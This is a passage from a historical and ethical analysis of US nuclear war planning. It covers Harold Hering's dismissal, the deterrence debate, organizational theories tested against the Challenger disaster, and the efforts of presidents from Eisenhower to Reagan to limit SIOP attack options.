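In 1973, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a missile launch officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War and was expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. The Air Force was open with its trainees about the weapons' effects. In The Kirkwood Call's *They Did What* (2011), a former trainee at the same base recalls spending two or three days watching classified films about them. The students then received a form on which they promised to launch if they got a valid order from the president.

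Hering wanted to know how he could be sure a launch order was lawful. As he explains in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he was satisfied with the checks on launch crews. Two officers had to turn their keys at the same time, and both carried pistols in case one tried to force a launch. But his instructors never mentioned a check on the president. After class one day he asked whether there was one, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience," because he would have to rely blindly on the judgment of one man.

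The Air Force took him out of training about six days before graduation. Superior officers said he should have more faith in the country's leaders and that he had no "need to know." In an interview quoted in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he answered, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being." The Air Force withheld his promotion, took away his flight pay and security clearance, and forced him to retire after he exhausted his appeals. He became a truck driver and later a counselor for the Salvation Army.

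General Russell Dougherty, a commander of SAC, wrote that Hering had repeatedly agreed to turn his key but always added a condition, such as that he must think the order legal or be convinced that a launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. Hering's letter supports his denial, because in it he promised to obey. Even so, a commander who needed certainty might well have worried about an officer who announced a conflict of conscience in advance.

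The answer to Hering's question was that nobody could stop the president. William Perry, defense secretary in the 1990s, told Radiolab that only the president can order a nuclear war and that nobody has the right to countermand the decision. Hering's concern was also reasonable. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, President Nixon told two congressmen in the summer of 1974, during the Watergate scandal, that he could pick up a telephone and in 20 minutes 60 million people would be dead. Hering's case alone cannot show how often the Air Force punished such questions, but officers who heard about it had good reason not to ask their own.

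### Does deterrence justify the planning?

Sonya McMullen, a missile launch officer from 1997 to 2001, defended the military's position to Radiolab. The whole system is based on deterrence, she said, and if the other side doubts that the United States will respond in kind, "then it doesn't work." On this view, Hering's question was dangerous because it might make an enemy doubt the threat. Planners help make the threat believable, and if it prevents a war, they may save millions of lives. In *To Kill Nations*, Kaplan also credits Air Force leaders with building a credible deterrent.

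Whether such planning saves lives on average depends on how much less likely it makes a war, and how much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear threats there would be a 10 percent chance each decade of a war that killed 50 million people. The expected toll would be 0.10 × 50 million, or 5 million deaths per decade. A plan that would kill 500 million people lowers that toll only if it cuts the chance of war below 1 percent. For a plan that would kill 100 million, the chance has to fall below 5 percent. The larger plan is better than the smaller one only if it makes war less than a fifth as likely as the smaller one does.

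Believers in nuclear deterrence usually assume that it works almost perfectly. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that nobody expects this of ordinary deterrence, such as the threat of prison, and raises the question of what would follow if nuclear threats were no more reliable. Defenders can reply that leaders will take far more care to avoid nuclear war because it is so much more frightening than prison, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a fairly dangerous system could have the same record. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still be about 45 percent.

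Deterrence could also justify making a plan without justifying carrying it out. Once an enemy has attacked, the threat has failed. Retaliation might destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons, but it would also kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. Moshe Halbertal, an Israeli military ethicist, told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that no nuclear retaliation is morally acceptable. Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article about Hering, agrees and urges launch officers never to turn their keys. The official reply is that open debate among launch crews would weaken the deterrent and might invite an attack. If that is true, deterrence works best when the crews do not think through beforehand whether they should launch, or at least not aloud. Radiolab's hosts asked McMullen how she weighed the need for a just reason to launch against the need for a credible threat. She called it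 a dilemma and did not resolve it.

The size of the plan is harder to defend. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg argues that American nuclear forces were never meant mainly to deter a surprise Soviet attack. He thinks the government designed them mainly to limit Soviet retaliation after an American first strike, so that it could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict over its allies. The National Security Archive (2018) also reports that the aim of limiting damage strongly influenced the number and types of weapons the United States acquired. Defenders can fairly answer that protecting allies is also a form of deterrence. But limiting the damage already looked doubtful by September 1963. General Leon Johnson told Kennedy that month that the United States could not avoid "unacceptable damage" in a nuclear war, yet the plan kept the option of striking first.

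Much of the plan's detail could not have deterred anyone because it was secret. Soviet leaders could estimate how many bombers and missiles the United States had, but they could not know that planners had assigned about three weapons to each aiming point when fewer might have been enough.

Deterrence is an especially poor justification for the attacks on China. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving differently. SIOP-62 called for striking China whether or not it joined the war, so Chinese leaders who knew this would have had no reason to stay out. Officers who assumed that Moscow and Beijing would always fight together may not have noticed the problem. But Shoup had pointed out that the war might not be China's, and even someone who fully accepted deterrence could object to the plan for that reason.

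## Do general theories of organizations explain it?

Eden drew her five explanations from nuclear planning alone. Other researchers have built theories from rocket launches, oil spills, massacres and prison executions. If nuclear planning is one case of a common pattern, those theories should explain it too. Each explains only part of it, mainly because the people these researchers studied either did not expect a disaster or did not work out its scale in advance.

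### The O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets were steel tubes that workers stacked in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and engineers relied on putty to keep hot gas away from both. In a 1977 test they filled a case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the joint opened when it should have closed. Such a gap could make the backup ring useless. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted to change the design, but the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not expect significant problems. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which President Reagan appointed in 1986, describes the joint's later history.

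| Date | What engineers found | What Thiokol and NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring on the second flight | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure | Listed the joint as a single point of failure that could kill the crew, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
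| February 1984 | Gas had burned rings in two joints on the tenth flight | Calculated that gas could burn away 0.090 inch at most, found that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, a primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and gas had burned the backup too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
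| August 1985 | The lack of a good backup in the joints between segments was "most critical" | Told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying |

The limit of 0.090 inch left a margin of about 5 percent. It applied only if the ring sealed, so it did not cover the ring that lost 0.171 inch. NASA blamed that failure on a leak test too gentle to reveal a bad seal, and ordered a test at higher pressure. But the test forced air into the joint, which blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then jetted through the holes. On the first nine flights, with lower test pressures, only one joint between segments had shown damage. After the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had damage there. Thiokol and NASA knowingly accepted this because they wanted to be sure that each joint would pass its test.

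On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, 34 people at three sites discussed by teleconference whether to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then withdrew the advice, although engineers continued to object. According to the Online Ethics Center, one Thiokol executive who had sided with the engineers changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own management. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the engineers' objections. The joints were at 31°F at launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later.

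During the teleconference the managers had compared the flights with damaged rings and seen no connection with temperature. They left out the flights without damage. Once those are included, only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damage, but all four flights at 63°F or below did. (These counts cover only the joints between segments. The Commission's own table shows damage to nozzle joints on many warm days, which probably made the pattern harder to see.)

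### Mistake or misconduct?

After the Commission reported, most people believed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she believed it too, and had picked the case as an example of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that the procedures allowed all three. Members of the Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", for instance, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the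 risks they could not remove were acceptable.

Vaughan's explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) has three parts. She calls the first "the production of culture", because the engineers and managers were producing a shared belief about what was safe. When engineers found a damaged O-ring, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analyzed it and declared it an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent.

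She calls the outside pressures that kept launches going "the culture of production." The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and judged the agency by its efficiency, and engineers are trained to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, while at the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

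Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody intervened. Everyone knew about the damage, but the way NASA passed information upward hid how serious it was. Thick packages of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan argues that structural secrecy and the other two factors together normalized the deviance and, on the night before the launch, the cold as well.

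Vaughan had unusually good evidence, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. In her book, she warned that the same budget pressures were returning and that the system would produce another accident. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after a piece of insulating foam struck it at launch. Foam strikes had a long history too, and in a later comparison of the accidents she quotes the shuttle program manager as saying of the foam, "We were comfortable with it."

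Even so, Vaughan probably clears NASA and Thiokol of too much. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan reads "catastrophe" as a bureaucratic category that NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, so he meant more than the category. That December another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. NASA also broke its own rules when Marshall did not report a launch constraint to the next level of management. Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the O-ring problem to be taken off the list of open problems while he was still working on it. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

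Vaughan's account works best for the years before 1985, when managers and engineers agreed about the risk and the engineers who later objected had helped to write the assessments. In the last six months before the accident, a few people did expect a disaster. Boisjoly disliked her explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the danger. It does not say which, so the summary fits both Vaughan's account and the view that managers knew.

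### Nuclear planners had no test flights

Structural secrecy fits the nuclear record well. The officers who approved SIOP-62 in Omaha had not seen the target list, and few officials ever read the estimates of deaths. Vaughan's emphasis on conformity also fits. She concluded that people following the rules had caused the accident, and Burke similarly complained that using every weapon was within the ground rules.

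Her central idea does not fit nuclear war planning. NASA's engineers started with a standard, that hot gas should never touch the O-rings, and then measured each departure from it. Every launch gave them a result, but nobody ever carried out a SIOP. Its planners were trying to achieve the projected destruction, so it was not an anomaly they had learned to explain away. An engineer who signed a risk assessment expected the crew to come home, while a planner who assigned three weapons to a ground zero expected them to destroy the target if the president gave the order.

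The planners could stay calm because they did not expect the order to come. In this respect they did resemble the engineers, since every year without a war seemed to confirm that deterrence worked, just as every safe landing seemed to confirm that the joints worked. Normalization of deviance may explain growing confidence in deterrence, but it can't explain why the planners accepted the contents of the plan.

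### Plans that cannot work

Some plans for a catastrophe describe things that nobody knows how to do. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) examined plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and clean up enormous oil spills. He calls them fantasy documents and argues that they have no chance of succeeding, but assure the organization and the public that somebody is in control. Oil companies had plans for a major spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, and Clarke found the accepted strategies unrealistic. After BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, Grist (2010) interviewed him about the company, which seemed to have no real plan beyond the device meant to shut the well.

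His method is to compare what planners promise with what their organization could do. This is easiest after the plan has failed, which makes the theory look stronger than it is. A fairer test is to ask beforehand whether anyone has done something similar on a comparable scale. Louisiana officials could have cited a precedent for their plan to reverse the traffic on highways out of New Orleans, but there was none for proposals to run a country after a hydrogen bomb attack.

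Oakes (1993) explains in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* why the US government wanted such a plan. Deterrence depended on Americans being willing to risk a nuclear war, and they would be willing only if they thought they could survive one. Civil defense was supposed to persuade them that they could. Its "bible" was the report of Project East River, which a group of universities completed for the government in 1952. The group admitted that an attack would do more damage than most officials realized, but it divided the attack into phases and the phases into tasks, until it seemed "possible to do something effective about each part."

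From 1954 the government rehearsed the attack every year in an exercise called Operation Alert. In June 1955, about 15,000 federal employees, including Eisenhower and his cabinet, left Washington for 31 secret sites. Reporters covered the event from a White House-controlled press center in Virginia. The 1956 exercise simulated 97 hydrogen bombs exploding over 52 cities. For it, a hospital in Canton, Ohio, evacuated 270 volunteers playing patients, including Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts. Wright City, Missouri, served stew and hot corn flakes to families playing refugees from St. Louis. The head of the country's main labor federation telegraphed Eisenhower that union members would not strike during the emergency.

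Eisenhower had stopped believing in the plans by the time the cabinet discussed the 1955 exercise, but the exercises continued. He said in that discussion that the ordinary ways of running the country would "simply not work" after such an attack. The following January he read a secret report on a Soviet strike and wrote in his diary that survivors would be "digging ourselves out of ashes". The 1955 exercise had assumed 8.2 million dead and 6.5 million injured, or about 9 percent of the population. The secret report put the share needing medical care at 65 percent. Some of the gap is justified because the two assumed different attacks, but the public saw only the smaller number.

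Civil defense could have saved lives, but its promise that American life would go on more or less as before was a fantasy. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee calculated in 1954 that evacuating cities could save about five million lives in a high-altitude attack, and people can survive in a shelter even if the water plant is destroyed. Oakes therefore goes too far in concluding that civil defense was either impossible or unnecessary. Oakes reasons that it needed working roads, water plants and hospitals, and that if those had survived, the country would already have come through. Mian and Pelopidas quote Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's remark in January 1977 that it was "incongruous" to plan for nuclear war "and not to save its society."

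Clarke's theory is about plans that cannot do what they promise, so it explains much less about targeting, where the weapons would have worked. Kistiakowsky and Burke complained that SIOP-62 would destroy targets several times over. The plan was also secret, so it could not have reassured the public. The fantasy was the official claim that the United States would "prevail" in a nuclear war.

### How ordinary people take part in mass killing

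In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman published "Violence without Moral Restraint", an essay on massacres that governments order or tolerate. His main example was My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians five years earlier. Kelman thought an explanation should start with what weakens the restraint that normally stops people from killing, rather than with hatred. He identified three processes that weaken it.

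Authorization means that someone with legitimate power orders or approves the act, so those who carry it out feel that the moral choice is no longer theirs. Routinization turns the work into a series of small technical steps, and people concentrate on doing each step properly. An organization can divide these steps among offices, where staff take the other offices' cooperation as a sign that nothing is wrong. Dehumanization deprives the victims of their identity as individuals and their membership in a human community.

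Kelman relied on historical cases and on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. He and Lee Lawrence had also surveyed Americans after the trial of William Calley, an officer at My Lai. About half said they would shoot civilians if ordered to, though such answers only show what people think they would do, or think they should say.

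The first two processes, authorization and routinization, closely match the nuclear record. The president issued written guidance, and the staff turned it into strike timing sheets. Dehumanization fits less closely. The soldiers Kelman wrote about used a contemptuous name for the villagers, but American planners mostly didn't refer to Soviet civilians at all and left them out of the calculations. The planners' jokes about baby rattles suggest they remembered that civilians lived near the targets.

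Albert Bandura, another psychologist, developed a longer list under the name "moral disengagement". In his theory, people normally behave decently because they would condemn themselves if they did not. He lists eight ways to switch off that self-condemnation, and each has a counterpart in nuclear planning.

| Mechanism | Counterpart in nuclear planning |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The plan prevents a war |
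| Euphemism | "Bonus" and "collateral" damage |
| Comparison with something worse | Losing our freedom would be worse than a nuclear war |
| Shifting responsibility upward | Only the president can give the order |
| Spreading responsibility | Each officer handles a few steps of a plan with more than a thousand ground zeros |
| Ignoring the consequences | Damage expectancy leaves out fire, fallout and deaths |
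| Dehumanization | The Air Force "targets shoe factories" |
| Blaming the victim | The enemy would have brought it on itself |

Bandura had experimental support for parts of this. In a 1975 study, he and two colleagues had students punish other people's bad decisions with what the students thought were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they had overheard someone describe those people as animals, and when they shared responsibility for the punishment with others. Thirty years later he helped survey staff at American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, and staff who comforted the prisoners and the families showed the least. The survey can't establish whether the job changed these people or whether people who already thought this way were more willing to do it.

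The fact that all eight mechanisms fit is less impressive than it looks. Someone who sincerely believes that a plan prevents war counts as disengaged under the first heading, and the theory gives no way to tell whether that person is making an excuse or is right. With so many mechanisms, it is also hard to think of a harmful institution that would not fit.

Kelman and Bandura explain how people could take part, and they add some general evidence to what Eden found among planners. But a staff could be just as obedient, and just as detached from the victims, when writing a plan with 300 weapons as when writing one with 3,267. Neither theory predicts that an assurance of 75 percent would become 85, or that the spare bombers would all get targets. Vaughan similarly says that *Crimes of Obedience*, the 1989 book Kelman wrote with V. Lee Hamilton, identifies the historical and organizational forces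 at work but does not trace the step-by-step process.

### Do people simply neglect rare disasters?

A theory of organizations may not be necessary, because people in general are bad at worrying about disasters that have not happened lately, as Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He compares nuclear war to pandemics and asteroid strikes, which are rare in any one year but very likely in the long run. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and few can remember Hiroshima. A long quiet period makes them more confident, and Rendall's example is NASA before *Challenger*. They also respond weakly to scale. When one war killed eight times as many people as another, participants in one experiment treated it as only twice as large. By that measure, a plan that would kill 212 million people would feel about twice as bad as one that would kill 26.5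 million.

Rendall's second argument doesn't depend on any mistake. He calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good, because people alive now get the benefits while most of the expected cost falls on later generations. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. An official who serves for four years then has a 96 percent chance of leaving before it happens, although the chance of a war within a century is 63 percent. Postponing the problem works well for each official in turn. (Rendall's claim that war is nearly certain in the long run requires the risk not to fall too fast. If it were 1 percent this decade and halved every decade after that, the total could never exceed 2 percent.)

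The best evidence for neglect comes from opinion surveys. In the 1980s, 44 percent of a group of students in New Hampshire thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least even, and 88 percent did not expect or want to survive one. More than half were involved in social or political causes, but only 12 percent were involved in anything to do with the nuclear arms race. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, they most often said that it was a worry for the distant future and that unemployment or inflation mattered now.

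This may explain why voters put so little pressure on governments to change their plans. It explains the planners poorly, since they thought about nuclear war every working day. If neglect had been the main cause, the plan would probably have been small and out of date, but the JSTPS produced a huge one and revised it constantly. Worrying about nuclear war also does not necessarily turn people against nuclear weapons. Rendall reports that the Americans who see the greatest threat of a nuclear attack more strongly favor keeping them.

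### Exterminism

The British historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson offered the most sweeping explanation in a 1980 essay, "Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization". He argued that the arms race had acquired a momentum that nobody's intentions could explain. He used "exterminism" for the weapons and everything that sustains them, including, as quoted by Mian and Pelopidas, "the social system which researches it, 'chooses' it, produces it, polices it, justifies it". The quotation marks around "chooses" reflect his doubt that the weapons were really chosen. Laboratories, manufacturers, armed services and politicians on both sides depended on the next weapon, and each side's new weapons justified the other's.

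Unlike Kelman and Bandura, Thompson was trying to explain the growth of arsenals, and the American figures fit his account. In March 1958 Eisenhower's national security adviser, Robert Cutler, told the president about a war game with seven million kilotons of explosions. Cutler thought that explosions on that scale might extinguish life on the planet, but he also passed on the military's request for all the weapons the country could produce. The stockpile grew from about 7,000 weapons that year to about 20,000 in 1960. In 1964 McNamara estimated that roughly 400 weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a society, yet by 1967 the United States had more than 31,000.

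Exterminism is very hard to test, though, because it includes so many institutions that almost any decision to build a weapon confirms it. It also doesn't explain why one arsenal grows larger than another. Mian and Pelopidas find exterminist structures in nine countries, but most of the smaller nuclear powers have stopped at a few hundred weapons or fewer. The worldwide number of warheads has fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 13,000, which is difficult to reconcile with a system driving toward extermination.

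Rosenberg argues that SIOP-62 grew because planners kept applying their rules and nobody above them set an effective limit. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than exterminism. Unlike exterminism, it also implies that a firm limit from above would have made the plan smaller, a claim that could turn out to be false. Eisenhower and Kennedy both had the authority to impose such a limit and had heard how many people the plan would kill.

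## Why did shocked presidents change so little?

In November 1958, after hearing that an American attack would kill 196 million people, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation that people could endure. But according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), he thought the projected destruction was about right and objected only to going further. The attack would already "paralyze the Russian nation", so he saw no reason to require its "100 per cent pulverization".

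Two years later Eisenhower had an actual plan, SIOP-62, in front of him. Kistiakowsky told him, among other criticisms, that it committed the slower follow-on bombers to the first strike even though the alert force alone would do extensive damage. Burr writes that Eisenhower was dismayed by the plan's destructiveness but approved it anyway. He was about to leave office, and even Kistiakowsky had recommended approval. In one of his last memos, Gates asked the Joint Chiefs to keep refining the plan.

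Kennedy heard his first estimate of the results of a nuclear war on July 20, 1961. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the briefing "an awesome experience" and remembered Kennedy turning to him and saying, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive thinks Kennedy probably said this after the July 20 briefing.

His officials were already trying to change the plan. That May, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric had sent the commanders a memorandum, drafted by Ellsberg, asking how they could spare cities, keep some forces in reserve and leave out countries that were not fighting. The commanders agreed that more flexibility would be good and listed ways the plan was already flexible, such as the ability to recall bombers. On September 5 a White House paper, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, warned that the two concepts behind SIOP-62 "may well be inappropriate"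 to the crisis over Berlin. SIOP-62 was still the only plan Kennedy had when the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on it eight days later.

According to the Strategic Air Command history, Power told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961, and again in June, that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. In July he said that if no new guidance arrived by August 1, his staff could go ahead with the old guidance. The new guidance reached Omaha on October 30.

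### McNamara's five options

The new guidance divided the attack into three tasks. The first was to destroy nuclear forces outside cities, the second was to destroy other military forces outside cities, and the third was to destroy urban industry and the military forces and government offices near it. Planners combined these tasks into five options. With clear warning of a Soviet attack, a president could strike first, either at nuclear forces alone or at all military targets outside cities. After a Soviet attack, he could choose either of those strikes or one that included cities.

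This was a real change, because SIOP-62 had treated the cities as part of a single attack. The president could now also spare China, which answered General Shoup's objection. Including the smaller variations, the staff counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action.

The damage goals changed much less. Burr reports that the guidance for SIOP-63 required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The draft guidance for SIOP-62 asked for severe damage to half the industrial floor space in major urban areas. McNamara's version accepted less severe damage but spread it over more of each city. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

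Leaving out the cities would also have saved fewer people than it might seem. A 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths at 70 million if the United States attacked both military and urban targets without warning. The Defense Department estimated that an attack on military targets alone would kill 55 million if the weapons exploded at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. By those figures, sparing the cities would have prevented about a fifth of the deaths.

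The planners doubted that the new options would work. McNamara argued that sparing Soviet cities would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. SAC's historians replied that nobody could know whether the Soviet Union would accept this reasoning. They also shared Admiral Parker's doubt that communications would survive well enough to direct a selective attack. Officials were still raising these sensible objections a decade later.

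SIOP-63 took effect on August 1, 1962, and Kennedy received a briefing on it in September, a month before the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara later said that in a crisis he could have cut an attack down to the right size himself. That confidence may explain why, according to Burr, he never pressed for a more systematic revision. But it is hard to see how he could have cut down an attack that way, since the bombers' routes and timing depended on one another.

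### Destroying "viable" societies

In September 1963 McNamara was looking for a way to decide how many missiles were enough. He favored 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force wanted at least 1,250. He told Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required enough force to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as killing 30 percent of its people and destroying half its industry. He meant this as a standard for buying weapons, and it gave him an argument against buying more.

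By June 1964 similar language had appeared in a review of the guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64. The National Security Archive, which obtained the review, attributes some of its wording to McNamara. The Joint Chiefs' staff found that meeting the existing goals would already destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society. China would be harder to destroy because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. The staff said that killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people, would take "an exorbitant weight of effort".

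The staff therefore proposed an easier goal for China: attack 30 cities instead of 50, kill 30 percent of the urban population and destroy half the industrial floor space. By the review's figures, 30 percent of the urban population would be about 34 million people. The proposal would have cut the number of deaths the planners aimed for by more than 80 percent, but the reason the staff gave was that each additional weapon achieved less beyond the largest cities.

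The staff also suggested using "population loss as the primary yardstick" for attacks on cities. Earlier planners had counted buildings and ignored people. The staff intended population loss as a goal, not a limit. Historians do not know whether the planners adopted the suggestion.

The same guidance did cap damage expectancy for a single aiming point at 95 percent, but it exempted the highest-priority targets, which were the ones most likely to receive several weapons.

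### The end of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee

McNamara also got rid of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which had given presidents their estimates of what a nuclear war would do. Its last report, in 1964, was about a military crisis in Western Europe. James Goodby, who worked on it, recalled that it raised problems Pentagon planners were not considering, and implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would cost the allies more than McNamara had said. McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing, according to Goodby, and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee.

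McNamara did not mention the disagreement in his memorandum to President Johnson. He wrote that other Pentagon offices already did the same work better, and that the annual studies, useful in 1958, now had only marginal value. This was at least partly true, because the estimates had become repetitive and the subcommittee had already moved on to other subjects. Goodby thought McNamara's real concern was that the subcommittee gave military officers a way to reach the White House without going through him. Johnson agreed to the proposal, and the subcommittee was gone by early 1965. Later presidents could still get casualty estimates, but only from the departments whose plans and budgets were at issue.

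### Nixon and Kissinger look for something smaller

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, received their first briefing on the plan on January 27, 1969, a week after the inauguration. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) reports that the briefing startled them, partly because they could not imagine using any of the options in a real crisis. In May Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

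The plan still had five options, although planners had rearranged them since 1962. In 1971 they looked like this:

| Option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first at nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first at nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first at military forces and cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate against nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
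| Retaliate against military forces and cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest option used about 3,200 weapons, three quarters as many as the largest. That was about as many as the whole of SIOP-62 used, though many of the newer warheads were less powerful. A president who wanted to show restraint would still have had to launch all 3,200. The options had grown partly because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile.

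Kissinger called this the "horror strategy" and asked for alternatives. The Joint Chiefs answered in 1969 that the plan was fine and changing it would weaken it. When Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird forwarded their report, Kissinger wrote on the covering memo, "What does this mean?" The following March he flew to Omaha to learn more. SAC's commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported to Washington that the visit had gone well and that his staff had "deliberately not gone into" certain aspects of the SIOP with Kissinger, the president's closest adviser on the subject.

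The White House did not always persist either. When Kissinger raised the subject at a meeting in July 1970, Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. Kissinger had also requested some of his many studies partly to keep the agencies busy and out of White House decisions.

Progress came after Laird appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, in 1972. Nixon signed a directive based on its work, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, on January 17, 1974. It ordered a wide range of limited options that could end a war at the lowest possible level of fighting. James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, turned the directive into instructions for the military that April. The instructions covered the large attacks in detail, requiring moderate damage to about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy, but discussed limited options only in general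 terms. The resulting plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing and after he had resigned. According to Burr, it contained no limited strikes.

Kissinger had moral objections to the old plan. He said in 1973 that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality". But he mainly wanted threats that an enemy would believe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, he at first found some of the proposed limited options "too timid" because he thought a mild strike might encourage the enemy to keep fighting.

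Some officials thought smaller options were a bad idea. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's advisers at the State Department, sent him a paper warning that such options might weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor at SAC, doubted that Soviet leaders would regard any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. If Lord and Meyer were right, smaller options might have led to more deaths by making it easier to begin using nuclear weapons. So an officer who resisted the White House could have been trying to prevent a nuclear war as well as to protect SAC's methods.

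### Carter's and Reagan's orders

Two months after President Carter took office, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that most of the available options remained "massive in both direct and collateral damage". Carter ordered a review of targeting in 1977, although the Defense Intelligence Agency describes him as reaffirming the basic goals at the same time. Brown (1978) forwarded the results in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* and told Carter that they suggested major changes in both policy and the way planners worked.

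The result was Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed on July 25, 1980. It directed planners to aim mainly at military forces and the leaders who controlled them, to limit "collateral damage to urban areas" and to let a president hold back attacks on some targets. It also called for staff who could plan new attacks during a war, using the latest intelligence.

Colonel William Odom, the Brzezinski aide who drafted much of PD-59, would have preferred to abolish the SIOP. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) reports that he realized SAC was too powerful for that. He kept a section on prearranged attacks to avoid "shock[ing] the SIOP people and SAC". He had therefore given up some of what he wanted before the directive reached the president.

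In October 1981 President Reagan replaced Carter's Presidential Directive 59 with National Security Decision Directive 13, which kept much of the earlier directive's approach. The new directive provided for holding back attacks on political and economic targets, so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose and a reason to stop fighting.

The planners in Omaha followed neither directive closely. In the mid-1980s a group of Pentagon civilians under Frank Miller obtained targeting data that officials like them had never been able to see. They found that the plan contained no truly limited attacks, and that the options meant to spare cities would have destroyed them anyway. For several years, then, two presidents could have unknowingly ordered the destruction of cities they meant to spare.

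Burr takes this account from Miller's contribution to a general's memoir. Miller later led the effort to correct the plan, so he had some reason to describe the earlier situation as bad, and the documents that could confirm his account are still secret. But the account fits what Brzezinski reported in 1977 and what Kissinger found in Omaha in 1970.

### From the president's desk to Omaha

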